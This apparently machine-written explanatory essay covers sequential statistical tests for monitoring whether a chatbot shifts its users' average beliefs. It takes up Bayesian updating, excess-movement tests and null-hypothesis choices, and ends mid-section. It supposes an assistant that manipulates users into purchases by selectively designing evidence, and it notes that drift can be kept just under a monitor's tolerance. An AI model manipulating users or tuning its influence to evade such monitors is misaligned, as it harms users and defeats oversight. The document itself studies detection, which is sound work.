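# Anytime-valid sequential tests for drift in the average beliefs of AI users

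## Why repeated checks of users' beliefs need a special kind of test

An anytime-valid sequential test is a statistical test for data that arrive gradually. The person running it can check the results after every new observation and stop at any time, and the chance of a false alarm still stays below a limit chosen in advance. Companies already use such tests to compare two versions of a website. The same tests could track how a chatbot affects its users' opinions. An AI service with millions of users might shift their views on some question slightly, and always in the same direction, without any user noticing. The shift would show up only in the average, so anyone who wants to catch it early has to check the average repeatedly. Repeated checks with an ordinary significance test raise the chance of a false alarm above the chosen limit.

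The operator, the company behind the service, is the obvious party to do the checking. It can ask users a survey question and give a random subset of them a different assistant for comparison. An outside auditor could do the same with the operator's help, or could pay its own panel to use the service. A regulator would more likely ask for the results than gather the data itself. A European regulator has some reason to ask, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

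Anyone who repeatedly checks users' beliefs needs a number to track. Persuasion researchers usually show people a statement, such as a policy proposal, and ask how far they agree with it on a scale from 0 to 100. A group's average belief on that question is the mean of its members' answers. Belief drift is a change in that average in a stated direction, for a defined group of users and a defined question.

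### Why one point matters

A drift of one point is negligible in a single conversation but adds up across a large population. Suppose 100 million people's views on a question are spread around the midpoint of the scale, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 25 points. If every one of them moves one point towards agreement, about 1.6 million cross from disagreeing to agreeing. In a vote on the question, the margin would change by about three percentage points.

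Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told AI models to argue for a position on UK policy and compared the effect of a single conversation with that of a neutral chat. Among the participants who answered again later, the AI's effect was 12.9 points right after the conversation and 1.9 points five to ten months on. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that, for GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgment lasted at least 14 days, and participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likable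 and convincing as the neutral one. Asking users whether they felt pushed would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs.

Those chatbots had a persuasive goal, which most deployed assistants don't have, or shouldn't. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by having 4,088 Americans simply discuss policy proposals with one of six models. On questions about US politics, individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0 to 10 scale. That figure counts changes in either direction, including those that would have happened without the conversation, so it does not measure drift in the average answer. It does show that individual answers change enough that a drift could be hard to see.

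Nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations with an AI add up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a social network in which users pass an AI's small bias on to one another. The long-run average opinion shifts by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, depending on how stubborn the simulated users are. The 2026 persuasion experiments leave compounding to future work.

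### Drift is not manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is a harmful subset of it, in which the persuader bypasses the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Unlike these two terms, drift refers only to the change and not to how it came about. It can follow from manipulation, from good arguments, from a chatbot that has no aim but mentions one side's evidence more often, or from a news story unrelated to the chatbot.

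The tests can detect only drift. More data on average beliefs won't show whether manipulation caused it, because very different causes can produce the same average. In the experiments on UK policy, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasive effects, so a chatbot that misinforms and one that informs could produce identical curves. A model can also attempt a good deal of manipulation without changing the average. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, and found that the frequency of a model's manipulative behaviours did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

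### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose a chatbot service asks users in 2,000 conversations a day to rate the same statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and records each change. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, because people answer carelessly, reconsider, or learn something. The operator wants to detect an average shift of 1 point.

A single conversation provides almost no evidence of a small average shift in beliefs. If the chatbot moves people up by one point on average and the changes follow a bell curve, about 52% of users will move up and 48% down, compared with an even split if it has no effect. Averaging many changes makes the shift easier to detect. Individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, so the mean of 2,000 changes has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 22 divided by the square root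 of 2,000, or about 0.49 points.

The null hypothesis is the statement of acceptable behaviour that the test may refute. For this service, the simplest null hypothesis is that the average change is zero. A more useful one would be that beliefs move no more than in a comparison group of users whom the operator has randomly assigned to a neutral conversation, an earlier model or no assistant. A false alarm is an alarm raised while the null hypothesis is true. An ordinary 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. It computes a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true, and raises the alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. For a single day's data, that means an alarm whenever the day's average is more than 0.96 points from zero.

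Power is the probability of an alarm when a drift of a given size exists. For a drift of one point, the one-day test has a power of about 53%. More days of data would raise the power quickly, and the ordinary test would be adequate if the operator could wait two weeks and test only once.

But a chatbot that passed its tests before release may behave differently afterwards. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists model updates and changing user populations among the reasons. A drift could begin on any day, so the operator will want to check every day. The day of the alarm then depends on the data. Statisticians call it a stopping time, which is a time set by a rule that uses only the data collected so far. An example is to stop on the first day the p-value falls below 0.05. A rule to stop the day before the average turns down would not qualify, because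 it requires data from the next day.

### What daily looking does to an ordinary test

Suppose the operator pools all the changes since launch every evening and runs the 5% test on them, and suppose the chatbot in fact has no effect whatever. The numbers for this situation have been known for decades. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when an analyst repeats a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced points in a growing body of data:

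| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

If users' beliefs are tested once a day, a harmless chatbot has about a one in five chance of setting off a false alarm within ten days, and a better than even chance within three years. These figures are for one question and one group of users.

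Each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. Ten looks at ten separate batches of data would give a false-alarm rate of 40%. Ten looks at a running total give a rate of only 19%, because each total includes the data from earlier looks, but the rate still rises with further looks. When there is no real effect, the average approaches zero as data accumulate, but the threshold for an alarm moves towards zero too. Measured in standard errors, the average keeps fluctuating, and it will eventually cross any fixed threshold. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states that, under typical conditions, someone who can keep collecting data until the p-value falls below the threshold is certain to reject a true null hypothesis.

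Repeated checks with an ordinary test are certain to produce a false alarm only if data collection never ends, but the error rate rises long before then. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, simulated several rules for stopping early. Even a rule that included a power calculation had more than double its nominal error rate by 10,000 observations. The hypothetical service collects that many in five days.

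People sometimes test their data repeatedly as it comes in without meaning to cheat. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known study of "power posing" whose lead author later disavowed it, partly because the team had run about 25 subjects, checked the results, then run 10 more, then 7, then 5. At the time, this had seemed like a way to save money. The paper also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. This is a serious problem for an outside auditor, who can rarely detect repeated checks from the data alone. An operator's report of p = 0.04 looks the same whether it came from one planned check or the fortieth.

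### Stricter thresholds, and a better idea

This problem arose first in clinical trials, where statisticians partly solved it by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Pocock calculates that keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% requires a significance threshold of 1.58% at each look if there are five looks, 1.06% if there are ten, and 0.75% if there are twenty. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with nearly the same figure for ten looks, 1.07%, four years before Pocock. Pocock applied the rule to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, the difference between them was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter threshold, and he called it interesting but inconclusive.

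This approach requires someone to decide in advance how many checks there will be. That is practical in a clinical trial, which ends after a set number of patients, but a chatbot service has no planned end date. Some checks will also be unplanned, prompted by a newspaper story or an engineer's hunch.

A better approach is to replace the p-value with a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets each day that the next batch of users will drift. The odds are set so that the game is fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler then cannot expect to profit, whatever the betting strategy and whenever the gambler stops. At most one in twenty such gamblers can ever turn one dollar into twenty. If more did, and stopped there, gamblers would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the operator raises the alarm when the gambler's fortune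 reaches twenty dollars, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the chatbot is changing users' beliefs, the fortune of a sensible bettor tends to grow. The fortune on any given day is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 two-group studies with no true effect and looked at each one up to 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of the studies, in line with Pocock's table, while a betting test gave them in 2.2%. But the betting test has less power than a single test planned for a fixed sample size. When Patra and Jha added a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the betting test had detected it in 48% of studies by the time each group had 400 members, while a single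 test planned for that size would detect it about 81% of the time. By 1,000 members per group, the betting test had reached 92%. An operator who planned to look only once, on a day chosen in advance, would do better with an ordinary test.

### What exists so far

The statistical tools are well developed and are starting to be applied to related problems. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a betting test to tell whether a model's behaviour has changed, but it tests the model's outputs, not its users. Xie argues for sequential alarms on deployed models and lists calibration, hallucination rates, refusals and fairness as things to monitor, but not users' beliefs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) adapts the method to opinion surveys in which respondents choose between profiles, such as those of political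 candidates, whose features vary at random. Across common designs, the chance of stopping early often exceeded 50%, and the average reduction in sample size was often more than 25%.

The persuasion experiments are large and careful, but researchers run each one once and then analyse it. DeliberationBench comes closest to a monitor. It compares the opinion changes that follow a chat with those that follow organised deliberation among citizens. Hewitt and colleagues offer this comparison as a tool for evaluation and monitoring, but they report only a single experiment. No published system appears to run a sequential test on the beliefs of a chatbot's users. All the parts exist, but combining sequential testing with persuasion research is still a proposal.

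## What a shift in average belief does and does not show

Suppose the chatbot service from the last section finds that its users' average belief on some question has risen by two points. An assistant that merely informs people can cause such a rise, so an auditor who treated it as evidence of manipulation would end up accusing honest systems. By a theorem about rational belief, people who process information correctly can't expect it to move their beliefs in any particular direction, but this doesn't imply that the average will stay the same when a million users answer one question.

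### Why a Bayesian expects no change

A Bayesian is someone who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. Take a claim that is either true or false. The person starts with a probability p that it is true, called the prior, and then receives a signal s, meaning any piece of information that is more likely in one case than in the other. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability, called the posterior:

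P(true | s) = P(s | true) × p / P(s)

Here P(s) is the overall probability that the person gave to receiving that signal, whether the claim is true or false. The person's expected posterior is the sum of the possible posteriors, each multiplied by the probability of the signal that leads to it. Multiplying by P(s) cancels the denominator, so each term becomes P(s | true) × p. Some signal has to arrive, so the values of P(s | true) add up to 1, and the expected posterior equals the prior, p.

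For example, a person might have a prior of 0.5 for a claim and then receive a signal that is right 60% of the time. A signal in favour of the claim raises the probability to 0.6, and a signal against it lowers the probability to 0.4. The person considers the two signals equally likely beforehand, so the expected posterior is 0.5.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is a martingale, and so are a Bayesian's beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior. They also prove that any such distribution can be produced by some signal, so Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction.

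### Whose expectation it is

The expectation in this theorem uses the person's own probabilities, so P(s) is how likely that person thought the signal s was. Someone who knows the truth, or who has a different opinion, would assign the signals different probabilities and get a different average.

*Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) illustrates this with a die. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the die is loaded. A loaded die shows a five one time in five instead of one time in six. If she throws a five, her probability that the die is loaded rises to about 11.8%. Any other number lowers it to about 9.6%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, these average 10%. But if the die really is loaded, fives come up more often than she expects, and her average posterior is 10.064%. Francetich and Kreps prove that whenever the signals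 come from the true state of the world, a Bayesian's average posterior for the truth is never below the prior, and is above it unless the signal is uninformative.

The same thing happens when users start out wrong on average. Honest information moves their average belief towards the truth, and more accurate information moves it further. Suppose an assistant discusses many claims to which users give a probability of 40%, and 80% of those claims are true. If each user gets one honest signal that is 60% accurate, the average belief rises from 40% to about 41.5%. With signals that are 90% accurate, it rises to about 65%.

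On a disputed question, nobody can tell the auditor which answer is true. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people disagree about a claim but agree on how informative the evidence is, each expects the evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own. They expect more informative evidence to bring it closer still. An operator who gives those same claims a probability of 80% would therefore expect the rise from 0.40 to 0.415 whether or not the operator is right. So people on both sides of a political dispute can sincerely expect an honest assistant to move users their way, and can be suspicious when it doesn't.

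Users can also be wrong about the assistant itself. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a person who isn't sure that a signal comes from the stated source. Suppose a user with a prior of 0.5 thinks there is an even chance that a 60%-accurate signal is pure noise. The user will move only to 0.55 or 0.45. This follows Bayes' rule given the user's distrust of the source, but an observer who takes the signal at face value would think the user had violated it. Noor and Yang also report a result by the economist Pooya Molavi for cases where the observer doesn't know how people think their information arises. It implies that, for a claim that is either true or false, any average shift is compatible with Bayesian updating unless people started out certain. A shift in the average therefore can't show that users reasoned badly or that someone made them do so.

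### The shared-truth problem

The difficulty is worst when a monitor asks many users about the same claim. Suppose the claim is true, every user starts with a belief of 0.5, and the assistant gives each of them an independent, honest signal that is 60% accurate. Then 60% of users get a signal in the claim's favour and move to 0.6, while the other 40% get a misleading signal and move to 0.4. The new average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

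Every user in this example is a perfect Bayesian and the assistant has misled nobody on purpose, yet the average belief has risen by two points on the 100-point scale. For the service from the last section, that shift would be about four standard errors on the first day. With a million users, it would be about 90. A test of "no drift" would correctly reject the null hypothesis, because beliefs did drift, but it would be false to accuse the assistant of manipulation on that basis. No choice of threshold would prevent this mistake, since more data only make the rejection more certain.

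If the claim had been false, the same honest signals would have lowered the average to 0.48. Across many claims, half of them true and half false, the shifts cancel and the average stays at 0.5. The martingale property holds for a population in this sense, as an average over possible truths. All the users who answer one question share a single truth, so adding users measures the shift on that question more precisely, but averaging over truths requires more questions.

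The more informative an assistant is, the harder it is to detect a small bias from average shifts in belief. Suppose an assistant gives honest signals but also pushes every answer up by one point, and the auditor has enough users to know each question's average shift exactly. If the signals are 60% accurate, they shift average belief up or down by two points, depending on the truth. An ordinary test at the 5% level would then need about 31 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the push. At 75% accuracy, the honest shift is 12.5 points in either direction, and the test needs about 1,200 questions. At 90% accuracy, the honest shift is 32 points, and the test needs about 8,000.

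These figures are probably too favourable, because they assume each user gets a separate signal. A model that draws on the same training data in every conversation is likely to give many users the same argument. If all users receive one shared signal that is 60% accurate, their beliefs all move to 60% or all move to 40%. The honest shift is then ten points, and the test needs nearly 800 questions. The questions must also be independent, but twenty questions about one politician's record may depend on only two or three underlying facts. The shifts cancel only if users' starting beliefs are right on average. For example, about half of the claims they rate at 50% must be true.

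Some questions have a separate answer for each user, such as whether that user has a vitamin deficiency or would save money by changing electricity supplier. For these, a million users can have close to a million separate true answers, and the average over users behaves much more as the theorem requires. The questions that worry people most, about politics or public health, rarely have a separate answer for each user. For those, the monitor needs a null hypothesis other than "no change", such as one about the difference between users and a comparison group.

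### Influence that leaves the average alone

The opposite error is also possible, because an assistant can change what people do without changing their average belief. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses what kind of investigation to conduct but must report the result truthfully. The judge starts with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%.

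Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of these 60 are guilty, so the judge's posterior for each of them is exactly 0.5, and she convicts them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She knows that the remaining 40 are innocent, so her posterior for them is 0. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation.

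An assistant that earns commission could do the same. Suppose a savings product suits 300 of 1,000 users, but each user thinks there is a 30% chance that it suits them and will buy it if they come to think the chance is at least 50%. With full information, only those 300 would buy. By choosing which checks to run on each user's finances, the assistant could get 600 to buy while the average belief stayed at 30%. A monitor that recorded only the average would miss this large change, which would be visible in the number of purchases or the share of users at 50% or above.

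The example works because the judge must either convict or acquit. Evidence that lowers the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can nearly always gain by designing the evidence if the other person has a finite number of options and there is any information the persuader would want to share.

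But the average stays fixed only if the judge understands how the prosecutor selected the evidence. If she wrongly believed that the investigation always revealed the truth, she would be certain of guilt in 60 cases out of 100, and her average belief would rise to 0.6. The prosecutor example shows that selective evidence need not move the average, but it may well do so in a real service, because most users know little about how a chatbot chooses what to mention.

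### Does belief movement match what people learn?

Since the average can mislead in both directions, it makes sense to look for a test that uses more of the data. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021) offers one candidate. The idea is that a person who changes their mind a lot should, on average, also become more certain. Someone whose probability for an election result keeps swinging between 35% and 75% without settling is probably reacting too strongly to each piece of news.

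Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by the squared change in belief, added up over time. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of information arrives. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction. If belief moves from p to q, excess movement is (2p − 1)(p − q). A Bayesian's expected q is p, so expected excess movement is zero. It is positive when beliefs tend to drift back towards 0.5, and negative when they tend to drift away from it.

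When a belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the movement is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.24, also by 0.01, so the two are equal. This holds for any move that starts at 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero. An assistant that moved every undecided user from 0.5 to 0.6, or to 0.9, would therefore pass this test.

The test does little better with users who start elsewhere. A push from 0.3 to 0.4 gives an excess of +0.04, and a push from 0.7 to 0.8 gives −0.04. If users' beliefs average 0.5, a uniform push in one direction produces no excess movement on average. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests would be more powerful against drift towards one particular answer. The prosecutor also passes the test, because the judge's average movement and the average reduction in her uncertainty are both 0.06.

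The test can detect faulty updating. Beliefs move too much when people overreact to news or neglect what they knew before, and they generally move too little when people underreact or show confirmation bias. But people also make these errors without using AI. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified.

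The size and direction of the error also depend on how strong the signal is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Participants made too much of signals that were less than about 64% accurate and too little of more accurate ones. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. An honest assistant that offers many small considerations could therefore produce excess movement because people overrate small considerations. The experiment found no clear bias for signals between 60% and 67% accurate, so the Bayesian arithmetic in the shared-truth example is a reasonable guide to how people would respond to such signals.

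The test also has practical limits. Its main version requires independent sequences of beliefs, and a million users' beliefs about one question are not independent because they all depend on the same true answer. Augenblick and Rabin also advise against the usual normal approximation unless total movement is at least 3. If each conversation adds 0.01, that takes 300 conversations, each about a separate question. Finally, the beliefs have to be probabilities, but most persuasion experiments collect agreement ratings, whose scale has no fixed meaning that would let anyone determine how much movement is too much.

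### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the same property with a regression. They fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the prior belief:

change = M × prior + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero, because the prior should not predict the direction of the change. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

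He and colleagues applied this to six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. The three exceptions all came from the paper-review task, with a prompt to stick to the initial view. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the contested opinions. A slope of 0.103 means a belief 0.20 higher at the start of a reasoning step goes with an update about 0.02 higher. On the forecasting questions, models with slopes further from zero made less accurate predictions.

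He et al. tested the score on the beliefs that models express while they reason. They did not test it on people who talk with a model, and they leave its use in human-AI systems to future work.

Using the slope is a drawback for monitoring users' beliefs because the score does not measure drift in the average. If an assistant pushes every user up by five points, the constant in the regression rises by five points and the slope doesn't change. The score does respond when an assistant moves users' beliefs further apart or closer together, which may be worth knowing.

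A shared truth also distorts the slope. In the example of the true claim with 60%-accurate signals, Bayesian users who start at 0.1 rise by an average of 1.3 percentage points, while those who start at 0.9 rise by only 0.15 because they have less left to learn. The regression slope would be negative even though everyone updated correctly.

### How noisy reports distort both tests

Both tests use reported beliefs, which contain random errors. A user whose actual belief is 60% may report 55% today and 68% tomorrow. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out how these errors affect each measure and proposes a correction.

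Movement is a sum of squares, so if each report has an independent error with variance σ², the two errors in each measured change add 2σ² to movement on average. They don't have a similar effect on the reduction in uncertainty, because they shift the measured uncertainty equally before and after. Regression to the mean also biases the slope, because a user who happens to answer too high before the conversation will probably answer lower afterwards without having changed their mind. For people who update correctly, the measured slope tends towards −σ² / (V + σ²), where V is the variance of true beliefs across users.

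Even modest errors in reported beliefs can substantially inflate measured movement. Suppose reports have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points around the middle of the scale. The errors then add 0.02 to movement, which is twice the real movement of a user who goes from 0.5 to 0.6. Augenblick and Rabin, who derived the 2σ² term, considered it a minor problem for their forecasters, whose beliefs changed a great deal over the life of a question. A single conversation changes beliefs much less, so errors of the same size matter more. The table compares the effect of these errors with some real changes in the same population, on a scale from 0 to 1.

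| What happens to users | Average change | Excess movement | Martingale Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone moves up by 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5 | 0 | +0.0125 | −0.10 |
| Everyone moves a tenth further away from 0.5 | 0 | −0.0125 | +0.10 |
| Nobody moves, but reports contain errors | 0 | +0.02 | −0.14 |

An auditor who ignored the errors would conclude that users were overreacting to the assistant when nobody had changed their mind. The average change does not have this bias, because random errors cancel out. It is also the only one of the three measures that detects a uniform shift in users' beliefs.

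Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using an earlier report. In place of the prior belief, they relate the change to the belief reported one step before it:

corrected M = Cov(change, earlier report) / Cov(prior report, earlier report)

The error in the earlier report appears in neither the prior report nor the change, so on average it adds nothing to either covariance. For movement, they estimate the noise from pairs of consecutive changes. An accidentally high answer makes one change too large and the next too small, so errors create a negative correlation between neighbouring changes, and σ² can be estimated from its size. They checked both corrections on a simulated agent that updates perfectly but reports with noise. Before correction, the slope was −0.035 and the excess movement was 0.024, both of which would suggest overreaction. After correction, neither differed detectably from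 zero.

They then applied the corrected measures to five language models choosing chemical and biological experiments. These models overreacted to new data, the opposite of the entrenchment that He and colleagues had found in other models and tasks. So neither error seems universal, even among language models.

An operator would need at least three reports from each user to apply these corrections to people, but a survey before and after a conversation provides only two. The errors also have to be independent across reports, which they won't be if users remember their last answer and try to be consistent. When persuasion wears off, as most of it did in the experiments on UK policy, the movement correction would remove part of the real effect along with the noise, because a rise followed by a fall produces the same negative correlation as a reporting error.

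## Choosing the null hypothesis when the truth is disputed

An auditor can test whether an assistant moves users' views on a $15 minimum wage more than some standard allows, but not whether it moves them towards the right view, because nobody can settle for the auditor whether that minimum wage is a good idea. The null hypothesis states the standard. If it is badly chosen, an auditor can run a sequential test correctly, with its guarantee against false alarms intact, and still accuse an honest assistant or clear a biased one.

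Six nulls seem worth considering. In the formulas, U is the true average change among people who use the assistant and C is the average change in a comparison group, both in points on the 0 to 100 scale. δ is a tolerance, and D is the average change among people who deliberate on the question with balanced information. L and R are the assistant's effects on agreement with a left-wing statement and its right-wing counterpart, respectively. S is the average squared distance between users' beliefs and the correct answer.

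| Null hypothesis | Formula | What rejection would mean | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' average belief does not move | U = 0 | The average moved, for whatever reason | Users' answers before and after |
| Users move no differently from a comparison group | U − C = 0 | Access to the assistant instead of the alternative changed the average | The same, plus a randomly assigned comparison group |
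| The difference stays within a tolerance | −δ ≤ U − C ≤ δ | Access changed the average by more than δ | The same, with more people |
| Users move as people do after informed deliberation | U = D | Users moved further than deliberators, less far, or the other way | Users' answers, plus a deliberation on the same question |
| Users move equally on mirrored political questions | L = R | One side's statement gained more from the assistant than the other's | Matched pairs of statements and a comparison group |
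| Users get no further from the correct answer | S after ≤ S before | Users' beliefs became less accurate | Many questions that later resolve |

### No movement, or no more than a comparison group

The no-movement null is the easiest to test because it needs no second group. An auditor who adopts it assumes that users should leave with the beliefs they arrived with. That is hard to defend when many users arrived misinformed, and on a question with one true answer, even honest information will move the average. The news will also move it. A scandal that breaks during the test can lower users' average opinion of a politician even if they asked the assistant only about recipes. The null makes most sense when the assistant has no business affecting the belief, as with a flight-booking assistant and its users' views on abortion, and when only minutes pass between the two survey answers.

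A comparison group controls for the news, since both groups live through the same events. If the operator forms the groups at random, a difference too large for chance must come from the assignment. But *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation* (2026) warns that random assignment alone does not identify the effect of the conversation that takes place. In its example, a researcher assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same "incivil" chatbot. They will probably have very different conversations, and the traits that shape each conversation may also shape their answers afterwards. So a rejected null would show that giving people this assistant changed their average belief, but not which arguments changed it.

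Choosing the comparison group is a value judgement, because the auditor accepts whatever happens to that group as normal. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read information cards that favoured one side. On health questions, a model with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a leaning that participants already had. To conclude from this that the model is harmless, an auditor would have to assume that the slanted cards are harmless too.

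### How the comparison changes the verdict

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would otherwise have done. A different alternative can change the sign of the effect as well as its size. The same problem is familiar in medicine, where a drug can look better than a placebo but no better than the existing treatment.

The measured effect of a persuasion experiment also depends on the comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told four models to argue that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Compared with a video on an unrelated subject, the conversations raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The models' effect is therefore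 about 20 points if people would otherwise have met no persuasion, and about 7 if a campaign would have shown them the advocate's video. In two US survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

An operator who compares users with people who had no conversation measures the assistant's whole effect, including the effect of any honest information, so a helpful assistant will usually fail the test. A search engine is a fairer standard for an assistant that people use to look things up. But most search engines now offer AI-written summaries, as *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. If both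 groups read text from similar models, the difference between them could be small for that reason alone. In many conversations about politics or personal life, the assistant probably takes the place of a friend. Friends are not neutral either, and an operator can ask people to talk to a friend but can't ensure that they do.

An earlier model is the most convenient comparison, but probably the riskiest. Suppose each new version moves users 0.9 points further than the version before it, and the operator tolerates a difference of one point. Every version passes, yet after five releases users move 4.5 points further than they did with the original. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping the original version running as a permanent comparison. Comparing one company's model with another's may not help. Hewitt and colleagues found no robust differences between six models in how they changed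 people's opinions, so a test of one against another would probably have detected no difference even if all six shared a slant.

Tappin doesn't think any comparison is correct in itself, but for someone who wants to know what chatbots do to society, the right comparison is with whatever chatbot use replaces. There is still little evidence about what that is, and the answer changes as more people adopt chatbots, because the friend someone would have called may now be busy with a chatbot too. The EU's AI Act has the same gap. It refers to decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could find no account of what "otherwise" means in the Act or its guidelines.

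### Tolerance bands

With enough users, a test will nearly always reject the null hypothesis of no difference, because two ways of getting information rarely have exactly the same effect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the hypothetical service, a test with a million people in each group would usually detect a difference of a tenth of a point. A tolerance band prevents alarms about differences too small to matter.

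Setting a tolerance requires someone to name the largest shift that an assistant may cause. In the earlier voting example, a one-point shift changed the margin by about three percentage points, so an election authority that would object to a one-point change in the margin needs a tolerance of about 0.3 points. The danger is that an operator who knows the limit is one point can move users by 0.9 points on every question and stay within the tolerance.

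Failing to reject the tolerance null doesn't show that the drift is within the tolerance, because a test with too few users will rarely reject anything. To claim that the drift is small, an operator has to test the reverse null, that the difference is at least δ in either direction. Rejecting it requires a confidence interval that lies entirely between −δ and δ.

It is easy to mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence of equivalence. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine. They decided in advance to treat effects between −0.05 and 0.05, on the scale of their statistical model, as practically zero. Research raised belief in true statements relative to false ones, and the estimated difference between the two tools was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The experiment found no sign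 that chatbots were worse than search, but it was too small to rule out a difference outside the band they had set, because the interval extends past the band at both ends. The researchers nevertheless took the fact that the interval encloses the whole band as support for equivalence.

### Deliberation as the standard

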